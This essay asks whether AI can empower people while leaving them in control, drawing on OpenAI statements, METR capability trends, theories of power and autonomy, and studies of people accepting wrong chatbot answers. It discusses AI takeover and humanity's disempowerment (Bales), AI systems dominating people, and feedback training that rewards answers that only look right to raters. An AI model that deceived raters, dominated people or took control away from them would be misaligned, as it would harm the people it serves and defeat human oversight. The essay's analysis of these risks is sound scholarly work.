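# Can AI empower people and leave them in control?

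## The promise that AI will empower people and the fear that they will lose control

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, published a short statement of what it thinks artificial intelligence (AI) is for. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, signed it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* begins with the belief that AI should maximise people's empowerment and "ensure that people remain in control of the future". The second aim reflects a fear common among AI researchers, including some at OpenAI, that people will lose control. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for common safety standards so that humans are not "left behind by unchecked progress", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control*. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance disagree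 about whether AI can empower people without causing them to lose control.

Empowerment is an increase in what a person or group can bring about by their own choices. Human control is people's ability to set, check, correct and stop what an AI system does. OpenAI's sentence therefore contains two claims, and it seems that either could come true without the other. If a few companies kept the strongest AI systems to themselves, watched them closely and could switch them off within a minute, people would be in control of AI, but almost nobody would have gained anything they could use. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, warned of a similar future in which a handful of companies hold the power. Suppose instead that an AI cured diseases and carried out any reasonable project people brought to it, but nobody could correct or stop it if it went wrong. People could then bring about far more than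 they can today, but they would have lost control.

Altman and Brockman rank control above empowerment. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes. Their wording fits that ranking, since to maximise empowerment is to push it as high as it will go, and to ensure control is to keep it above a minimum. An economist would write their sentence as a constrained maximisation: among all the ways of building AI for which control C is at least some floor c, choose the one with the most empowerment E. Either the option with the highest E already meets the floor, so the floor changes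 nothing, or it doesn't, and meeting the floor means accepting less E. Which of these holds for AI depends on how empowerment and control are related.

### Models, agents and what they can do

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers learned in training, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. A language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, and each wrong guess shifts the numbers slightly. The resulting model produces fluent text and contains a great deal of knowledge, but it does not reliably do what users ask, so developers also use human feedback. People compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their marks, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. This method rewards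 whatever the raters approve of, including wrong answers that look right to them.

An AI agent is a model given a task and software tools that let it open web pages, run programs, send messages or move money. It takes a step, reads the result and picks the next step, continuing until the task is finished. A chatbot can draft a letter to the bank, but an agent can also send it, read the reply and transfer the savings.

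Agents can now do long jobs this way. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their progress by the time horizon, which is how long a person takes to complete software tasks that an AI has a 50% chance of solving (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave METR's latest results in November. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which took both figures from the news outlet The Information. That is roughly a tenfold increase each year. The pace is better established than the exact length of the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty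 in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

Success half the time is also a low standard for anything a person depends on, and real work is messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times the horizon at Google. Models are also weaker at tasks that can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). So an agent that can be trusted to pay a bill on time, which anyone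 can verify, may still be a poor judge of how much risk a family should take with its savings.

Alignment is the fit between what an AI system pursues and what the relevant people want or value. It differs from control, and Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, list the two separately when they write that powerful systems must be "aligned with human intent, and subject to human control". A badly aligned agent may be easy to switch off. OpenAI worries more about a well-aligned system that people can't control. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's view that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

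### Four ways empowerment and control could be related

Suppose Ruth dislikes paperwork and lets an AI agent run her finances. It pays the bills, moves savings between accounts, renews the insurance and files her tax return. In the first year, she spends an hour a month reading a list of what the agent did and why, reversing a transaction or two, and changing her instructions when her plans change. In the second year, she stops doing this because nothing has gone wrong and the work is dull, but she keeps the password and the right to cancel.

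Perhaps control is part of empowerment. In the first year, Ruth's choices still determine what happens to her money, and the agent lets her carry out more of them than she could alone. In the second year, her balance may well grow faster, but less and less of the growth comes from her choices, so she is richer without being more empowered. Altman and Pachocki come close to this view when they say they want AI to help people do more of what they choose, and not to "replace human judgment about what matters". If they are right, the second half of OpenAI's sentence adds little to the first, because nobody could maximise empowerment while giving up control.

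One could reply that Ruth did choose, once, to let the agent do everything. Plenty of people put their pension into a fund and never open the annual letter, and nobody calls them powerless. The disagreement is about whether a single choice at the start can count as the source of everything an agent does afterwards. It plausibly can for a fund that follows published rules, since the saver could have known in advance what the fund would do. This is harder to say of an agent that finds new uses for the money every week.

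On a more modest view, people need control for their empowerment to last. Ruth then loses nothing on the day she drops the monthly review, but she loses later, when the agent misreads a tax rule, or when she has a child and it keeps saving for a sailing trip. With the review, she would catch either problem within weeks. Without it, she may not find out until the money has gone, and by then she may not understand her own accounts well enough to take them back. She would have moved from delegation, where she could reclaim the task at any time, to something close to a handover, which is hard or impossible to reverse, without ever deciding to.

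The two views would disagree even about an imaginary agent that never makes a mistake and always learns at once when Ruth changes her mind. If control matters only as a condition for keeping what she has gained, she loses nothing by giving up the review, but if control is part of empowerment, she does lose something. Experiments on error rates could not settle this disagreement, because it is about what empowerment is.

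It may also be that more of one costs some of the other. Ruth's review takes an hour, and if the agent has to wait for her approval she may miss a mortgage offer that lasts two days. In money, the review is worth keeping when

p × q × L > c

where p is the chance that the agent makes a serious mistake in a given month, q is the chance that Ruth spots it, L is the loss she then avoids, and c is what the review costs her in time and missed offers. Say the agent makes a serious mistake in one month out of a hundred, Ruth has an even chance of noticing, and noticing saves her $10,000. The review is then worth $50 a month, and many people would pay that to get out of it. A better agent lowers p. If its work also becomes harder to follow, q falls as well, and Ruth has less reason to look just when she is likely to trust it with larger sums, which raises L. Each month's decision to skip the review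 can be sensible by this arithmetic and still leave her, after some years, unable to run her own affairs. The formula counts only the month's losses, and leaves out what she forgets by not looking. A cost today and a benefit over ten years can both be real, so the trade-off and the condition may hold together.

People at OpenAI expect similar trade-offs, but they differ on what to give up. Altman can imagine periods in which the company would "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", where resilience means a society's capacity to withstand and recover from disruption by AI. Resilience is not quite the same as control, though control would help to secure it. Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, gives his own opinion in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) that people should keep their autonomy in using AI even if this means somewhat less security and economic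 growth. Neither of them estimates the size of the trade-off, which need not be fixed. A tool that reliably showed Ruth the three decisions worth her attention would cut the hour to five minutes and leave her with most of her control.

Finally, the promise and the fear may concern different people. In 2023 OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* proposed that people around the world decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, and that within those bounds each user have a lot of control over the AI they use. Under that arrangement, Ruth's monthly review doesn't affect what the public allows agents in general to do, so humanity has the same control over AI whether she keeps it up or drops it. OpenAI could then empower Ruth and keep humanity in control without either aim hindering the other. But this works only if what happens to individuals does not add up to a loss of control for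 humanity, and it might if a hundred million people dropped their reviews.

### One person, a group or state, and humanity

A person, a group or state, and humanity as a whole can each gain or lose power, and a gain for one can be a loss for another. Altman and Brockman want to preserve "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future", and seem to assume that these go together, which may often be true.

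AI could also give a state more power while its citizens lose theirs. Ball argues that rulers have always needed the cooperation of large numbers of soldiers and police to enforce their decisions, officials to run the administration, and workers to pay the taxes that funded it all. That need gave ordinary people something to bargain with. If machines can do the policing and the paperwork, and the revenue comes from data centres, a government can do more than before with less consent. Ball adds that this could happen while people go on voting as usual, so the survival of elections would not by itself show that citizens still had influence. His argument is a forecast and rests on machines replacing most of that labour, which they have not yet done. Still, it shows that "people remain in control" is too loose a phrase, since it would be true even if the only people in control were a dozen officials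 with an obedient system.

Empowering individuals can also harm everyone around them. Ball's own example is a world in which any individual, however malicious, could easily harm thousands or millions of others. Each person in that world could do more than anyone can now, but most would be right to want less of this power.

People can each control their own agent without together controlling what all the agents do. Suppose Ruth and everyone else with an agent like hers went back to monthly reviews, and a rumour spread about a bank. Millions of agents, most of them built on the same few models, could move their owners' savings out within the hour, and the bank would fail. At the end of the month, every owner would read that the agent had acted to protect the money, and approve. Nobody would have chosen the collapse, and no household's review, however careful, could have prevented it. An authority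 that could pause all the agents at once might have prevented it, but it could also freeze Ruth's agent on a day when she badly needed it to act.

For humanity as a whole, Altman fears that AI itself will come to set the course. In an interview summarised in EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he argued that this could happen by accident or by design. He called handing over control on purpose a "terrible idea", though AI executives were arguing in public that same month about whether people should ever do it. Ruth's second year involved a little of both, since she stopped the reviews on purpose and lost track of her own money without meaning to.

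## What it means to be empowered

After two years with her agent, Ruth has more money but knows less about what happens to it. Whether this makes her more powerful depends on what power is, which political theorists have debated for decades. Some define it as what a person can do, and others as what a person can get other people to do.

### Power to act and power over others

Power to act is the ability to attain a range of goals one might have. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin defended this sense of "power" partly on the grounds that the word shares its origin with the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean to be able. She concluded that power is "capacity, potential, ability, or wherewithal" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power*, 2005). The theorist Peter Morriss also treats power as an ability, which a person can have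 without using it. Savings that Ruth never touches still add to her power to act, because she could spend them.

Power over others is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do. In 1957 the American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power*, introduced it with a man on a street corner who commands every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would credit him with power over them, because they were keeping to the right anyway. A policeman who stands where most traffic goes straight ahead, and orders it to turn, does have power over the drivers. Dahl measured it as the difference between two probabilities:

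M = p₁ − p₂

where p₁ is the chance that someone does a certain thing if the powerful person acts, and p₂ is the chance that they do it if he doesn't. Dahl imagines a student, Jones, who has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so M is 0.98. If Dahl only asks politely and the chance stays where it was, M is zero.

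Dahl's measure of power doesn't depend on intentions. If his son always went swimming when asked to mow the lawn, but would otherwise have stayed at home, Dahl would have negative power over him. The measure also doesn't combine different kinds of power into a single total. Dahl could get ten students to sit an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He saw no valid way to say whether he or the police had more power, because the kind of conduct, the number of people and the change in probability can't be reduced to one scale.

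It can also be hard to see who has the power. A company president seems to run the company if his officials carry out every new policy immediately, but Dahl pointed out that the head of sales may have proposed each policy to him. Ruth would be in the president's position if she approved whatever her agent proposed.

A person can have power over others without taking power from them. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Adam Bales (2024) retells the philosopher Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and in order to improve their skills and further their careers. On Dahl's measure, the coach has a good deal of power over the players, since few of them would run laps at six in the morning unless the coach told them to. But this power also increases the players' own power to act, because they can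 now win games they would have lost. In *Rethinking Power* (1998), Allen argued that feminist writers had tended to stress either domination or empowerment, and so missed part of women's experience of power.

Theorists disagree about whether power to act and power over others are fundamentally the same. Allen counts power over others as a particular ability, the ability to impose one's will on them. Pitkin thinks the concepts differ too much to be merged. In either case, the two kinds of power differ in how one person's gain affects others. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich, and, as Bales notes, the patients who recover can also do more. But nobody can gain power over others without someone becoming subject to it. A promise to empower everyone therefore makes sense only if it means power to act.

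Dahl's measure is easiest to apply when it is clear that people would otherwise have acted differently. Steven Lukes, a British political theorist, argued that power may work best when no conflict ever arises, because the powerful have shaped what other people want. Suppose a mine owner also runs the town's school and newspaper, and no miner ever asks for a union. The owner gives no orders and makes no threats. Dahl's formula could in principle cover this case, with p₂ as the chance that the miners would have stayed quiet in a town with another newspaper, but there is no such town to observe. Lukes's view is attractive because it recognizes power in such cases, but it is also hard to check, since an observer who is sure that the owner caused the miners' contentment can dismiss anything they say to the contrary.

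### Why money and contentment are not enough

The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen asked what people are able to do and be. His capability approach, developed in the 1980s, separates a person's resources from her functionings, which are states and activities such as being well nourished or getting to work. Her capability is the set of valuable functionings that are really open to her. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives his example of a bicycle, which provides transport for most people but not for a person without legs, even if she finds the bicycle delightful.

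The example counts against judging how people are doing by their possessions or their satisfaction. She has a bicycle and is delighted, but she still can't get across town. How much a resource helps a person depends on her body, the roads and what her neighbours allow. The literature calls these conversion factors, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* uses them to separate real freedoms from merely formal ones. An AI agent that gives excellent legal advice in English does little for a tenant who reads only Bengali.

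Sen also distrusts satisfaction as a measure of how well people's lives are going, because people who expect little learn to want little. A landless labourer or a subdued housewife may therefore report being content. Sen called such wishes adaptive preferences. According to the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, he concluded that nobody should accept a theory which implies that the contented slave is leading a good life.

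Sen did not count outcomes either, because a person who fasts and a person who starves may be equally undernourished, but only the first could eat. Counting options also fails, which is a problem for any mathematical measure that only counts options. A tenth brand of washing powder and a vote in a democratic election each add one option, but the vote matters far more. And when a government eradicates malaria from a district, the people there lose the option of living with malaria but become more capable.

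Somebody then has to decide which functionings are valuable. Sen refused to write a list and left the choice to public argument and democratic decision. He thought this could settle many questions without full agreement. For example, people who value a unit of literacy at anywhere from a fifth to a half of a unit of health all prefer one unit of literacy and two of health to two of literacy and one of health. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum did write a list, of central capabilities for constitutions to guarantee. Her list protects people whom a majority might overlook, but gives them less say in what belongs on it.

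Naila Kabeer, who studies gender and development, defines empowerment in *Resources, Agency, Achievements* (1999) as the process by which people gain the ability to make strategic life choices that others had denied them. *Gender equality and women's empowerment* (Kabeer, 2005) gives examples of such choices: where to live, whether and whom to marry, and how many children to have. The process has three parts: resources, which include money, skills and claims on other people; agency, which is making choices and acting on them, even against opposition; and achievements, which are the results.

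All three matter because any one of them can mislead on its own. A woman may take a factory job because she wants independence, or because she is so poor that she has to take any work she can find. She earns a wage either way, but only the first case looks much like empowerment. If she instead depends on a husband or father for money, she may have plenty of it but few choices. Kabeer adds that people must be able to see alternatives as well as have them, since a wife who can't imagine leaving a violent husband is hardly choosing to stay.

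Kabeer also distinguishes between performing an assigned role better and changing it. In India, child deaths fell as more women learned to read, which she takes as a sign that women had become more effective as mothers. The gap between girls' and boys' death rates also narrowed, which impressed her more because it went against the belief that daughters are worth less than sons. Education was also linked to more say at home in rural Bangladesh, where women with secondary education took part in an average of 2.3 household decisions, compared with 1.1 for women without education. But families that send daughters to secondary school may well be more willing to listen to them, so the figures don't show how much of the difference was due to schooling.

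Kabeer's definition of empowerment is in one respect much narrower than OpenAI's promise. OpenAI wants to maximise people's empowerment, and that includes people who are already powerful, such as a billionaire who gains an AI agent. Kabeer (2020) argues in *Three faces of agency in feminist economics* that someone who always had plenty of choice may be powerful but cannot be empowered, because they were never disempowered. At a talk reported by BroadAgenda, she also warned against confusing empowerment with rising living standards and wellbeing, which are good but do not necessarily challenge anyone's power. IFPRI's *WEAI Glossary* (2025), which explains an index of women's empowerment in agriculture, still uses her definition. However, the index itself scores people on ten indicators and classes someone who is adequate in only five as disempowered, so it measures a woman's current position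 rather than the process of change Kabeer described.

Sen and Kabeer both face the awkward question of who may overrule a contented person. Kabeer (2012), in *Empowerment, Citizenship and Gender Justice*, discusses Menon's research on upper-caste Hindu women in the Indian state of Orissa, who keep to the family compound and regard their seclusion as a mark of distinction. Menon concludes that feminist demands for individual rights mean little to them. Kabeer objects that this treats a culture as uniform and does not allow for a woman within it who feels oppressed but keeps quiet. She borrows a better test from the philosopher Onora O'Neill: whether the people constrained by an arrangement could have refused or renegotiated it. That seems right to me as a test of the arrangement, but not of a person's wish to live under it.

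An observer can apply it without deciding whether a woman's contentment is genuine, but has to find out what would happen to her if she said no.

### The kindly master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit built a theory of freedom on a similar thought. He argued in 1997 that a slave is unfree even if his master is so kind, or so lazy, that he never gives an order and the slave works, marries and travels as he pleases. The master could still interfere tomorrow, for any reason or none, and nothing would stop him. Pettit therefore defines freedom as non-domination rather than the absence of interference. A person is free in this sense when nobody can interfere in their choices at will. Interference without domination is also possible, as when citizens pay a tax under a law they jointly control.

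Bales follows Pettit in holding that power can disempower people even if it is never used. The obvious objection is that power its holder will never use takes nothing away. If a master is certain not to interfere, the slave has every option a free man has, and his expected loss is zero. Bales grants that some people will deny that unused power disempowers anyone, and invites them to ignore what he writes about domination.

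Pettit's supporters can answer that the slave has to keep his master kind by watching his moods, laughing at his jokes and avoiding certain subjects. This is true with most real masters, but it doesn't meet the objection, because a slave who changes his conduct to please his master has already lost something, and Dahl's formula would include that loss. The better reply is that if non-interference were enough for freedom, a slave could free himself by charming his master into never giving another order. Charm may make slavery bearable, but it doesn't end it, because everything the slave does still depends on his master's permission.

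I find no way for either side to refute the other here,

 because they are measuring different things. The objector asks what the slave can do, and Pettit asks whose will it depends on. The reply has a cost, though. Any large enough crowd of neighbours could overpower any one of them, and if bare ability were sufficient, everybody would dominate everybody. Pettit therefore needs laws and institutions to count as real barriers, even though people could in theory tear them down. The same would hold for a capable AI system: a great deal turns on whether anything besides its own good behaviour restrains it, a question that the philosopher Robert Sparrow has raised about benevolent AI.

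A master may care about his slave as much as a coach cares about the team. Allen mentions a view on which power over someone is domination unless it is "exercised for their benefit", and a master who used his power only to help his slave would pass that test. He would fail O'Neill's, because the slave, unlike a player on the team, can't argue or leave. The company that runs Ruth's agent is somewhere between the coach and the master. If it can freeze her agent or change its instructions whenever it likes, she depends on its goodwill, but less so if she can move her accounts to a competitor in an afternoon.

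### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales uses these ideas to separate three ways in which AI could disempower people. Domination is being subject to another's illegitimate power and, on many accounts, can occur even if that power is never used. Incapacitation is losing the capacity to build a flourishing life, including the ability to find food and shelter and to form friendships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales needs these distinctions for a larger argument about whether powerful AI systems would disempower humanity, but they are useful outside that argument because each kind of loss can happen without the others.

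Suppose an AI system grows rich and becomes the main employer in a town. It pays well, but it can dismiss anyone without giving a reason. The workers buy houses and raise children, and the country's voters still make its laws, so people are neither incapacitated nor disenfranchised. Bales notes that such jobs might even help people build the lives they want. He still counts this as domination, because the system uses its power for its own ends, though some would say it isn't, since the workers gain from it. He would weigh the harm of domination against the wages.

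People can be incapacitated without being dominated even when no employer is involved. Automated firms might buy so much electricity and farmland in one region that the residents can no longer afford to heat their homes or eat properly. No firm can tell them what to do, and people elsewhere still decide how the world develops, but the residents' lives have become much worse.

People might live comfortably in self-governing towns while AI systems decide which sciences advance, who settles other planets and what civilisation becomes. These people would be disenfranchised, but whether they would also be dominated depends on whether a kindly master, who could interfere but doesn't, still dominates. AI systems with that much power could presumably take over the towns too, so on Pettit's view they already dominate the residents. On that view, the example shows disenfranchisement without domination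 only if something prevents the AI systems from taking over. Bales suggests that AI systems that cared about people might build institutions to restrain the others.

Under Bales's definition, humanity would not be disenfranchised if a single human dictator commanded every AI system on Earth, because humanity would still shape civilisation through him. Some eight billion people would have no influence. They would have lost a great deal, which Bales would classify as domination.

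### A piano, a remote control and a comfortable citizen

Three cases illustrate how the accounts of empowerment differ. In the first, a person gets a piano. In the second, another person gets a remote control to the universe with a million unlabeled buttons. In the third, a government gives a citizen good housing, medicine, travel and entertainment, but she has no vote, no right to protest and nobody to complain to.

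| Account | Piano | Remote control | Comfortable citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to act | Grows with practice | Hardly grows | Wide in private life, absent in public life |
| Power over others (Dahl) | Little or none | Enormous, but blind | She has none over her rulers |
| Capability (Sen) | Grows if she can learn to play | Does not grow until she knows the buttons | Large, with a serious gap |
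| Empowerment (Kabeer) | Only if others had denied her such choices | A resource without agency | Achievements without agency |
| Non-domination (Pettit) | No change | Puts everyone else at risk from her | Her rulers dominate her |
| Disempowerment (Bales) | None | None for her | Domination, and disenfranchisement if AI rules everyone |

A piano clearly empowers someone who can play it. She can sound ten notes at once, rather than the one her voice allows, and compose music that nobody could sing. She also stays in control, because the piano plays only what she chooses. But learning takes years, and to someone who never learns, a piano is like the bicycle. Google's music-research project Magenta built Piano Genie, a device that doesn't require years of practice. It has eight buttons, and software turns each press into a note on a full 88-key piano. The player controls when notes sound and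 how many sound at once, but not which ones. A beginner gains the ability to improvise right away. A trained pianist who switched to it would give up the choice of notes and get little in return. Whether the device empowers its user therefore depends on what she could do before and whether she cares which notes she plays.

With the remote control, the player's position is reversed, since she could cause almost anything but can bring about almost nothing on purpose. If one button cures malaria, she is free to press it in the sense that anyone is free to turn a safe's dial to the right numbers, but only someone who knows the numbers can open the safe. If she presses at random, she has one chance in a million of curing malaria and may well do something terrible instead. Pitkin's word "wherewithal" would cover the remote, but a definition based on the ability to attain goals would not.

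Dahl's measure, which ignores intentions, gives the strangest result. One press might change what millions of people do, so by this measure she has more power over others than any emperor had. Allen would disagree, because a person who doesn't know what a button does can't use it to impose her will. The case is some evidence for Pitkin's side of their dispute, since causing changes in what people do is different from being able to get one's way, and Dahl's formula measures only the first. If the buttons were labelled, she could do both. If the labels were too complicated for her and an AI system told her which button to press, she would get what she wanted for as long as the system was right and honest.

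The accounts disagree most about the citizen who lives comfortably but has no vote. Someone who counts only what she can do from day to day will find her better off than most people who have ever lived, and may add that a single vote almost never changes an election. By that measure, AI could empower her greatly even if nobody controlled it. Sen's comparison of fasting with starving is an argument against this view. A voter who stays home on election day and a citizen without a vote both have no effect on the result, but the voter could have voted and persuaded others to do the same. Sen also has reason to object because he leaves it to the public to decide which functionings are valuable, and this citizen's government has decided for her what a comfortable life includes.

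Kabeer and Pettit would go further and deny that the comforts empower her at all, Kabeer because she received them as a dependant and Pettit because she is still in the position of the kindly master's slave. Their view is uncomfortable because she may prefer her life to a poorer one with a vote, and a hungry person might reasonably give up a vote for the same comforts. It would be patronising to tell either of them that she had gained nothing. But if her government later cut off the medicine, or if she came to want something it did not provide, she would have no way to make it respond.

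## Personal autonomy when an AI advises, drafts or decides

Autonomy is forming one's own values and judgements and acting on them. A person can have money, a vote and no master and still lack autonomy if she lives by somebody else's judgements. Autonomy also differs from having many options, since people who govern themselves may gain no new ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002). Empowerment depends on people's own choices, so autonomy matters to it. If an AI model supplies the choices as well as the means to act on them, it is unclear whose power has grown.

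Suppose Ruth's brother asks her to lend him $8,000 to open a café. She could ask a model how loans between relatives usually turn out, have it draft her reply, or tell it to decide and reply for her. Philosophers disagree about what would make the decision her own.

### Accounts of autonomy

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt noted that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. On Frankfurt's account, people act autonomously when they wholeheartedly want to be moved by the desire that moves them. *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes this account as part of a very influential approach. If Ruth lends the money out of loyalty and is glad that loyalty moves her, the decision is hers. It is less clearly hers if she lends it out of guilt she wishes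 she didn't feel. Gerald Dworkin, another American philosopher, added that nobody must have manipulated the person's reflection on their desires.

But Ruth's reflection may be no more her own than her desire is. If years of family pressure made her want to lend, they may also have made her approve of wanting to. She could reflect on that approval too, but the same doubt would apply to the new reflection, and so on without end. Frankfurt later required only that people be satisfied with their motives, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explains as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". This stops the regress, but a model that praises every plan could quickly produce that kind of satisfaction.

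John Christman looks instead at how a desire arose. Roughly, a desire is a person's own if she would not resist the process that produced it once she understood how it worked. Ruth might be content to learn that stories about other families' loans had changed her mind, but probably not to learn that the model agrees with whatever its users type first.

Joseph Raz, an Israeli philosopher, thought that autonomy also depends on a person's circumstances. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) he imagined a man who has fallen into a pit, where he has enough food and can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, and a woman on a small island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Both may endorse every desire they act on, but Raz denied that either is autonomous, because the man's choices are all trivial and the woman's are all about staying alive. He thought autonomy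 requires an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. A manipulator can distort how a person chooses without removing any options. A model could do this to Ruth by mentioning only a loan and a refusal, when she could also give her brother $1,000 or help him apply to a bank.

Relational accounts of autonomy start from the fact that nobody learns to judge alone. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers of autonomy hold that people can have social ties and still decide their own course. *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Christman, 2025) mentions the idea that people need a social "scaffolding", which includes technology, to become and stay autonomous. An AI model could be part of that scaffolding.

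Some relational theorists, such as Marina Oshana, deny that a person under someone else's command is autonomous, even if she accepted it freely. On this view, a nun who vows obedience is not autonomous. Critics reply that "autonomous" would then describe only the ways of life the theorist approves of. Andrea Westlund takes a position in between, arguing that a deferential person is autonomous if she is ready to answer for her deference when others question it.

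### Relying on an adviser

Patients rely on doctors every day without losing their autonomy. A good doctor knows more than the patient about a drug but less about what the patient wants from life, so she explains the likely effects and lets the patient weigh them. The patient may also ask the doctor to weigh them. On most of these accounts, the patient remains autonomous as long as the doctor uses standards the patient would recognise and the patient can still refuse, but not if the doctor conceals a treatment she disapproves of or pretends to be certain.

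AI models differ from human advisers in ways that make this harder to judge. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), the behavioural researcher Steven Shaw observes that a human expert knows one field and is not always available. Human advisers also hesitate and sometimes admit that they don't know, which prompts the listener to think again. A model answers on any subject at any hour and seldom shows doubt. Deferring to it can still be rational in a well-defined task where it is more accurate than people.

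Ruth can therefore rely on a good model to explain how the tax office treats a family loan. But whether she owes her brother this kind of help depends on what she values. She could still ask the model for an opinion, as she might ask a friend, but its accuracy about tax doesn't make it an authority on that question. Drafting is harder to classify, because a draft can contain a judgement that nobody asked for. Suppose Ruth's real reason for refusing is that she doubts the café will succeed, but the model writes that she can't afford the loan at the moment. Her brother will think the problem is temporary and ask again in the spring.

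### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how readily people let a model's answer replace their own reasoning, which they call "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with offloading, in which a person hands over a particular task, such as a sum to a calculator, but stays in charge of the reasoning. Across three experiments, 1,372 people worked on problems with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants with access to a chatbot could consult it as often as they liked. They did not know that the researchers had instructed it to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting one to others, with a short explanation each time.

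In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems and adopted about 80% of the wrong answers it gave them. Their confidence was 77 points out of 100, compared with 65 for people working alone, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

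The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach unaided, and people working alone got more than half of the problems wrong. The 14-point fall in accuracy is a better measure, but it includes problems on which participants never consulted the chatbot. When they did consult it, the effect was probably about twice as large.

These figures also show why people might sensibly go on consulting a fallible model. If r is the share of problems that it gets right, access to it raises average accuracy when

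25.2 × r > 14.3 × (1 − r)

where 25.2 is the gain in percentage points when it is right and 14.3 is the loss when it is wrong. The condition holds once r exceeds about 0.36, assuming that people go on using it in the same way. Someone who only wants more correct answers should therefore accept a chatbot that is wrong half the time. But she would be accepting answers without being able to tell which ones to reject, and most accounts of autonomy require some ability to assess one's reasons.

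People can reject more wrong advice when they have a reason to check it. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave one group 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% in the other group. Ruth has a strong reason to think carefully about the loan, but she won't find out immediately whether she decided well.

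Checking also depends on people noticing that they don't know the answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Such details rarely appear in writing, and the model used in the study almost always got them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, those without AI declined 36% of the questions, and those who could ask the model declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. In another version, the model's answer appeared automatically, and people declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without it.

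In one of the experiments, access to the model raised participants' confidence from 30 to 76 points out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Paying people for accuracy helped a little. Participants in some groups gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. When the researchers reminded them of this before every question, they asked for advice less often, but those with AI still declined only 8% of the questions and got 16% right.

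The participants' mistakes were partly excusable, because nobody told them that the model would fail on these questions, and it is reasonable to expect a model to know about films. Marcoccia and colleagues also found that some stronger models frequently answered most of the questions correctly, though all of them failed the hardest. The experiments therefore show that an answer on the screen can remove the doubt that would have made people stop, but not how often AI misleads people in ordinary life. The same effect may occur in officials who approve an AI's decisions. It is also a problem for Frankfurt's later account, because people who feel no restlessness may just have stopped noticing what they don't know.

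### Situational disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for losses of autonomy in real conversations with the AI model Claude. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. The paper describes people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic, or their actions conflict with their values.

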